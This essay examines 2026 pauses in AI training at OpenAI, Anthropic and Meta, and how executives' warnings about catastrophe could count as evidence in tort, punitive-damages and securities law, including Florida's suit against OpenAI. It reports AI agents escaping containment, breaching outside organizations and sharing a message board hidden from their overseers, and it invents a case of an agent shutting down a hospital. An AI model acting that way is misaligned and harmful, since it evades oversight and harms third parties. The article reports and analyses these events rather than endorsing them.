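After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, Axios reported on August 18 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

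In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that it was investigating agents that had acted in "unexpected ways" on US government websites over the summer, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

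OpenAI resumed training on October 1, which it said was 11 days after the pause began, according to a quote in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At least some of the work had therefore stopped by September 20, five days before the public heard about it. This makes it seem less likely that bad publicity forced the pause than the order of events suggests, though OpenAI may have expected the news to come out.

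OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of agents attack its own research environments. Some of the agents escaped, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found and tightened its restrictions on internet access before it restarted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a separate review and said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, and any of them that lost money could sue.

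OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI later said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on November 17. Professional users therefore got a newer model at most seven weeks later than planned.

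### Anthropic's delays and Meta's

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November, according to Exame, it reported stricter rules for evaluations, including a temporary stop to some tests that gave models internet access.

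Meta is the weakest example. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so the delay also supported his argument.

In the most important exception to the pattern, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress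 by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei concedes it will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and suspended the general release of new frontier models.

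Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post skeptical of the announcement, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 filing that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The blogger is a harsh critic of Anthropic but still believes the company moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus could get it sued.

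**What three companies stopped or delayed in 2026**

| Company | When | What stopped | How long | Stated reason or preceding event | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer, announced Aug. 18 | Reinforcement learning for coming releases | Two weeks; largest run held until Aug. 28 | Breach of Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra on Sept. 3 |
| Anthropic | Summer, announced Aug. 31 | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Breaches during misconfigured tests | Stricter evaluation rules |
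| Meta | By mid-September | Launch of a Muse model | Length unclear | Safety and security concerns | Zuckerberg implied that no joint slowdown was needed |
| OpenAI | From Sept. 20 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained internet access | Training and internal use resumed Oct. 1 |
| OpenAI | Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Postponed from October | More time to meet safety criteria | GPT-6.2 models on Nov. 17 |
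| Anthropic | From November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Restart planned for January |

### What Anthropic stopped promising, and what it kept selling

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect on February 24. It dropped a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

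The revision suggests that Anthropic cared more about not falling behind than about keeping its earlier promise. But from that same month until June, it held back its Mythos model. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, Tech Trenches reports. The pretraining delay also came without a comfortable lead, since by Amodei's account the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has therefore departed from its written commitments both by withdrawing a promise to stop and by waiting when it no longer had to.

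Anthropic kept releasing most of its products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, ten days before the company's shares began trading. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models while it paused training. A company can reasonably consider a model it has already tested safer than one it is still training, but it is also much easier to give up unfinished work than sales.

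Six weeks is also a small part of a year in which development sped up. METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If progress stopped for six weeks and ran at double speed for the other 46, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it had previously made in about 21 months.

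### Calls to slow down together

By July 30, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development. The signers included Amodei, other founders, and several chief scientists. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recounts critics' objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop on its own.

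News of the Hugging Face breach made the request more urgent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI's models had shared an unofficial message board for months. OpenAI discovered the board only after the breach.

Altman then told his employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed Bloomberg's account of the meeting on September 11, three days after Coxon's resignation. The next day Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier," the essay he discussed on CNN. He proposed three steps:

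1. Companies would admit outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development.
3. The United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman said he agreed the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. It also quotes Musk's post, "Dario is right," which did not commit xAI to anything.

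On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported.

Even the commitment on evaluators has proved hard to keep. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but without the full access of an employee, to protect trade secrets. He still thinks admitting them does some good.

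Anthropic and OpenAI both want rules for everyone before they slow down much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He asked instead for a law with audits and limits on the speed of development. Altman and Greg Brockman answered the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that OpenAI was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards."

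**What companies did alone and what they proposed for everyone**

| Company | Did or promised alone | Proposed for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining, admitted evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors | A wait of 60 to 90 days, mandatory testing, and limits on training or deployment when safety lags |
| OpenAI | Paused training twice, postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, promised to admit evaluators, published a measure of its models' progress | Limits on how capable models may become before developers can monitor them |
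| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Zuckerberg implied that a joint slowdown was unnecessary |

The waiting periods offer a rare measure of how much competition limits a company's willingness to slow down. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time he thinks everyone should wait, though he has said the company may lengthen its own period.

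OpenAI's proposal depends on companies agreeing how to measure capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. Developers would stop at an agreed level until they had better ways to monitor their models. But each company tests its models on different text, and training after the pretraining stage can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, as Exame notes. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more capable, so Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

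### Did damages have anything to do with it?

By September 2026, Amodei's first estimate of the odds had been public for three years, and neither it nor Musk's had led to a pause like these. Then OpenAI's agents broke into one company, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. A company that took both extinction and embarrassing accidents seriously might behave the same way, so the pauses don't show that executives care only about accidents.

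Suppose that stopping to repair a containment system would cost a company $500 million, and that a serious escape would cost it $5 billion. If the company puts the chance of such an escape at 2 percent, the repair is worth at most $100 million (0.02 × $5 billion), so it doesn't stop. Then a model escapes without doing much harm, and the company raises its estimate to 40 percent. The repair is now worth up to $2 billion, so the company stops. Its leader's p(doom) may hardly have changed, but he learned from the incident what to repair and how likely the system was to fail again. He could not have learned either from a general estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

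The harder problem is to say what the $5 billion consists of. Damages could be part of it, since victims of a second escape could argue that the company had known about the weakness. But several other costs arose at the same time:

- **Investigations.** The Federal Trade Commission was already examining AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI between its two pauses. Both gave the company a reason to look careful.
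- **Reputation.** Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses," as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). It expects to suffer even if its own models do nothing wrong.
- **Scarce computing power.** Demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. A pause in training might have freed some chips for paying customers, which would have made it cheaper. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paused for this reason, and Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost."
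- **Anthropic's share sale.** The company chose to delay pretraining before it filed to sell shares, and Amodei publicized the delay 11 days after trading began. A reputation for caution might have helped the sale.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

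None of the three companies publicly named damages as a reason for slowing down. OpenAI wrote about security, its safety criteria and the need for common standards, and Anthropic wrote about holding itself to a higher standard. Anthropic came closest in its share-sale filing. CBS News reported that the filing warned about lawsuits and insurance, but those warnings described risks to investors, not reasons to slow down.

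The companies' silence is weak evidence that damages didn't matter. If a company's lawyers had recommended a pause for fear of a lawsuit, the company would have had good reason not to say so, since a plaintiff could quote the explanation in court.

Amodei discussed liability in his November essay as a question of policy. He wrote that regulation should not weaken existing tort law and that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wrote, in passages Mowshowitz quoted, that liability alone would not ensure safety. He wants companies to pay only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care." That standard is negligence, which could punish a company for a badly secured test but would probably not affect its decision to train a larger model.

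The pretraining delay is the best evidence that belief in the danger can itself slow a company down. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, it would cost shareholders about 1.1 percent of the company's value, assuming the same 10 percent return as before. That is $16 billion at the offering price, or 16 times the expected liability in the worked example. The true cost is probably lower, because other research continued and existing models stayed on sale. Amodei denies that an incident prompted the delay, but he decided on it after a summer of security failures at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

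The companies mostly paused for as long as they thought they needed to repair something or make it more secure, and planned to continue afterward. Liability could plausibly encourage more pauses of this kind, because a court can ask whether a company should have fixed a known weakness. None of the three has announced that it will stop building more capable models. In November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones, Exame reported. Neither company had adopted either course for its next generation of models.

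## How the warnings could count against companies in court

To persuade a jury that a company ignored a known weakness, a victim needs evidence of what its leaders knew. AI executives have talked about the dangers of their work for years, and a victim's lawyer can quote them. A company's public warnings can therefore raise its expected liability, by improving a victim's chance of winning or by making punitive damages more likely.

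### Which statements a jury could hear

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when its opponent uses it, and state courts have similar rules. The speaker doesn't need firsthand knowledge, so a jury could hear a chief executive's guess about the odds of catastrophe. However, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI barred Russell, an expert witness, from giving an opinion that rested partly on other people's odds.

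The rule covers what employees say about their own work while they are employed. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, so a plaintiff suing the company could probably quote his estimate of over 10 percent. Coxon announced his resignation in the same post as his warning, so Anthropic could argue that he no longer spoke as an employee, though the plaintiff could still call him as a witness. Christiano's statement might also fall outside the rule, because a director doesn't automatically speak for the company and he called the statement personal.

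A judge can exclude even an executive's own words under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs their value as evidence. Jurors who hear that a defendant might kill everyone may want to punish that defendant regardless of the facts of the case. The argument for exclusion is strongest when the lawsuit has little to do with extinction, such as one over bad tax advice from a chatbot.

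### What the plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, a warning helps show that the harm was foreseeable. A company would struggle to claim that nobody imagined an AI agent escaping if its chief executive had described the possibility on television. But courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so a rival that had the same information and gave no warning would be in much the same position. The plaintiff also has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which a forecast of catastrophe doesn't do.

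Under strict liability, a company can be liable for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, applies this rule to activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Many courts use an older list of six factors, which includes the activity's value to the community. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

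Amodei's 25 percent estimate supports the claim that the risk is large. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence may be more useful to a plaintiff, because it suggests that care wouldn't remove the danger. Anthropic could answer with Amodei's later remark that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths. It could also argue that AI is in common usage, citing the Restatement's example of power lines, which count as common even though only a few companies run them. A plaintiff would reply that hardly anyone trains frontier models, even though people commonly use chatbots.

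Punitive damages require much worse conduct than negligence. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. Florida requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which it also defines in terms of conscious disregard or indifference. The Restatement's definition of recklessness has two parts:

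1. The person knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious to anyone in his position.
2. The precaution would have been so easy, compared with the danger, that failing to take it shows indifference.

Under the second part, a jury could find running a badly secured test reckless much more readily than building the model. Closing an unnecessary internet connection is easy, but giving up a new model could cost a company a lead worth tens of billions of dollars.

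**What a general warning adds to a plaintiff's case**

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What "25 percent" adds | What would help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Foreseeable harm and a reasonable precaution not taken | Some support for foreseeability | A safety fix that the company rejected |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | A highly significant risk despite reasonable care, from an uncommon activity | Some support for the size of the risk | An admission that nobody can control the system |
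| Recklessness | Knowledge of the risk and failure to take an easy precaution | Very little about any one model | A failed safety test of the model that caused the harm |

### An invented case: an AI agent shuts down a hospital

Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that AI has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because companies lose control of their systems. A year later, an AI agent his company is testing escapes onto the internet and shuts down a hospital's computers. Three patients die. Their families and the hospital sue, and the jury puts their losses at $50 million.

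The interview is good evidence that the company could foresee losing control of an agent. It also shows that the company's leadership was aware of the risk, which matters because in California a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent shares the blame. But the interview doesn't show how this agent escaped, whether anybody knew about the gap in its containment, or what it would have cost to close that gap.

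The 25 percent estimate also covers every developer's systems, and the executive may have given it before his company built the agent. A court deciding on punitive damages would have to ask, as Weil does, whether the odds refer to one specific system.

Invented numbers show how little the interview proves about the executive's knowledge. Suppose that, before hearing about it, the jury thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he knew about the gap. If 60 percent of executives who knew of such a gap would have given a warning like his, and 50 percent of those who didn't know would have given one too, the interview raises the chance to only 23 percent:

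(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23

Suppose the plaintiffs find a message in which an engineer tells him about the gap. Suppose also that half of the executives who knew about the gap would have such a message in their files, but only 1 percent of those who didn't know would (perhaps because they never opened it). The message alone would then raise the chance that he knew from 20 to 93 percent.

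The famous lawsuit over the Ford Pinto depended on this kind of evidence. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and engineers knew of inexpensive fixes. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a badly burned passenger. A statement by Ford's president that cars kill thousands of people a year, though true, would not have been evidence about the Pinto's fuel tank.

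The AI company would argue that its chief executive was describing an industry-wide danger, and that he took it seriously enough to hire security engineers and ask for regulation. Those actions would be evidence against conscious disregard. The plaintiffs could reply that a man who publicly feared losing control of AI had particular reason not to test an agent with a working internet connection. That reply would be strong if they could prove he knew about the connection. Without that proof, it would mostly make him look hypocritical.

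If the jury found malice, the Constitution would limit punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down $2 million in punitive damages for $4,000 of harm. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and that a ratio of 1 to 1 might be the limit when compensatory damages are substantial. The plaintiffs in the hospital case could therefore expect at most about $450 million in punitive damages, and possibly only $50 million.

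Florida has its own cap, usually three times compensatory damages, or $150 million here. The cap rises to four times if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and a responsible officer actually knew that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and likely to injure someone. Proof of what the chief executive knew could therefore help raise the cap by $50 million. There is no cap if the company specifically intended to cause harm.

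The Supreme Court added another limit in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). A jury may consider the harm that the defendant could have done to the plaintiff, but it may not punish the defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. This is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal to charge for near-misses because the limit is constitutional, so a legislature can't relax it as it can the malice requirement.

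### Florida quotes Altman

Florida has already used Altman's warnings against him in a lawsuit. On June 1, 2026, the state sued him personally, along with five OpenAI entities, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and helped people plan violence. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his 2015 blog post on superhuman AI and his half-joking remark that year about great companies and the end of the world, and adds that this "cavalier attitude is no joke."

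The complaint also repeats Altman's statement that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to if AI attacked. The state argues that he planned for his own safety and ignored everyone else's. If he meant it, the remark counts against the idea that AI leaders have accepted the risk of death, because he was taking precautions against it.

In one of the complaint's ten counts, Florida claims that ChatGPT's design is defective partly because its dangers outweigh its benefits, and lists human extinction among the dangers it says OpenAI and Altman know about. The next paragraph of the complaint describes suicide, violence and addiction as the more immediate dangers. But Altman's blog post was about superhuman AI, which didn't exist, while the injuries in the lawsuit came from conversations with a chatbot.

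The allegations about particular products are much stronger evidence, and if Florida can prove them all, it won't need Altman's statements about the end of the world. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of a later model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, and cut months of safety testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. Several of the people whose cases the complaint describes used GPT-4o.

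Florida accuses OpenAI of gross negligence and reserves the right to seek punitive damages. State law generally requires evidence before a plaintiff may claim such damages, which may be why Florida has only reserved the right. The state also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. Penalties could therefore exceed ordinary damages, although a judge might well count far fewer violations.

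The complaint uses OpenAI's reassurances as well as its warnings. It alleges that the company's safety advertising was deceptive and that OpenAI failed to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction. Altman's warnings about extinction are a poor defense to the failure-to-warn claim because they are too general to tell a teenager what a chatbot might say to him when he is depressed. That generality also makes them weak proof of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o.

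On September 28, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has safety guardrails approved by a third party. The motion cites Christiano's statement on joining the board, an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind," and an open letter from 1,300 AI employees, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report. The motion calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man." Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, relied especially on Altman's recent warnings. The week before, Altman had told the UN Security Council that humanity could lose control over the future of AI, as Mesazhi's *Autoritetet e Floridës i kërkojnë gjykatës të bllokojë ChatGPT-në e OpenAI-t* reports.

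General forecasts are more relevant to Florida's request for an injunction than to a claim for damages, because the court has to decide whether irreparable harm is likely in the future. Christiano's estimate of a 4 percent chance of losing control within a year bears directly on that question. But his estimate covers AI developers in general, so Florida would still have to show that stopping OpenAI would reduce the danger. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), the state would let the company keep its existing models in use. The request therefore targets the decision to build new ones, which ordinary negligence law seldom reaches.

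No court has yet ruled on whether the warnings prove anything in this case. A federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). OpenAI has denied responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University that features in the complaint. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry—not just one company," according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

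### Would fear of lawsuits silence the leaders?

Current law gives executives little financial reason to stop giving odds, though a lawyer might advise it because punitive damages depend on what a defendant knew. In the hospital example, suppose such an accident has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and the interview raises the chance of a $200 million punitive award after an accident by 3 percentage points. The interview then costs the company an average of $300,000 a year (0.05 × 0.03 × $200 million). Anthropic took in that much about every two and a half minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

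The real cost could be higher. A frightening quotation might help a plaintiff survive an early motion to dismiss, and the company would then have to hand over its files. The cost would be far higher if courts could award punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. That reform would be meant to make companies more careful, but it could also make their leaders less willing to discuss the danger.

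Altman refused to give a number on July 30, two months after Florida quoted his old remarks. The lawsuit may have had nothing to do with it, because he had been softening his language since 2023, and he still warned the Security Council in September. Christiano became more specific after Florida used his words in its motion, and he gave higher odds in November. But he is not an executive and has less to lose from a judgment against the company.

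Employees who stopped recording risks would do more harm than leaders who stopped discussing them in interviews. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read his test report aloud in court might write a vaguer one, or not run the test. Negligence law partly discourages this, because a company may be liable for failing to test a dangerous product. A judge could also reduce the incentive to keep quiet by excluding general forecasts from evidence and admitting test results. Victims would lose little, because the forecasts prove little about a particular accident.

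Companies have less reason to fear that a safety pause will count against them. Under Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use a company's repairs or precautions after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke into Hugging Face would therefore be poor evidence of carelessness in that breach. But if agents escaped again in the same way, a new victim could point to the earlier repairs as evidence that OpenAI knew about the weakness.

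### What companies have to tell investors

Securities law discourages companies from staying silent about risks. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks of the investment in a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document misstates an important fact or omits one that the law required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

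The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is important enough to disclose depends on both its probability and its size. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, even a 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $15 billion. Anthropic could hardly have left catastrophe out of its prospectus when its chief executive had put the odds at 25 percent.

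Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have published prospectuses, but OpenAI has not. In June, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* predicted that OpenAI would file for a share sale within weeks, but Altman later ruled out going public in 2026. OpenAI's public warnings therefore still come from interviews, essays and speeches, and no securities rule requires it to publish a full list of its risks.

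Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious than Amodei's best-known interview. It mentions existential risk but gives no odds, and it describes the danger as dependent on safeguards. That is closer to what he told CNN six weeks before the filing than to his 25 percent estimate.

Leaving out the odds makes legal sense. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-sale document can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had printed 25 percent, investors could have asked how it got the number, and the company would have had trouble giving a good answer. Anyone who wanted Amodei's personal estimate could already find it in the news.

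A company also can't safely describe a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for warning of possible security problems without revealing one it had already found. Anthropic's models had already breached three outside organizations, so a prospectus that said only that they might do so someday would have exposed the company to a lawsuit. This rule pushes companies to disclose facts about actual failures, which are much more useful to accident victims than a chief executive's p(doom).

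A victim can use the prospectus as evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic's top executives and a majority of its directors had to sign the registration statement that contains it, so they would struggle to claim that they had never considered a catastrophe. But a routine list of risks provides little evidence about the specific gap through which one agent escaped.
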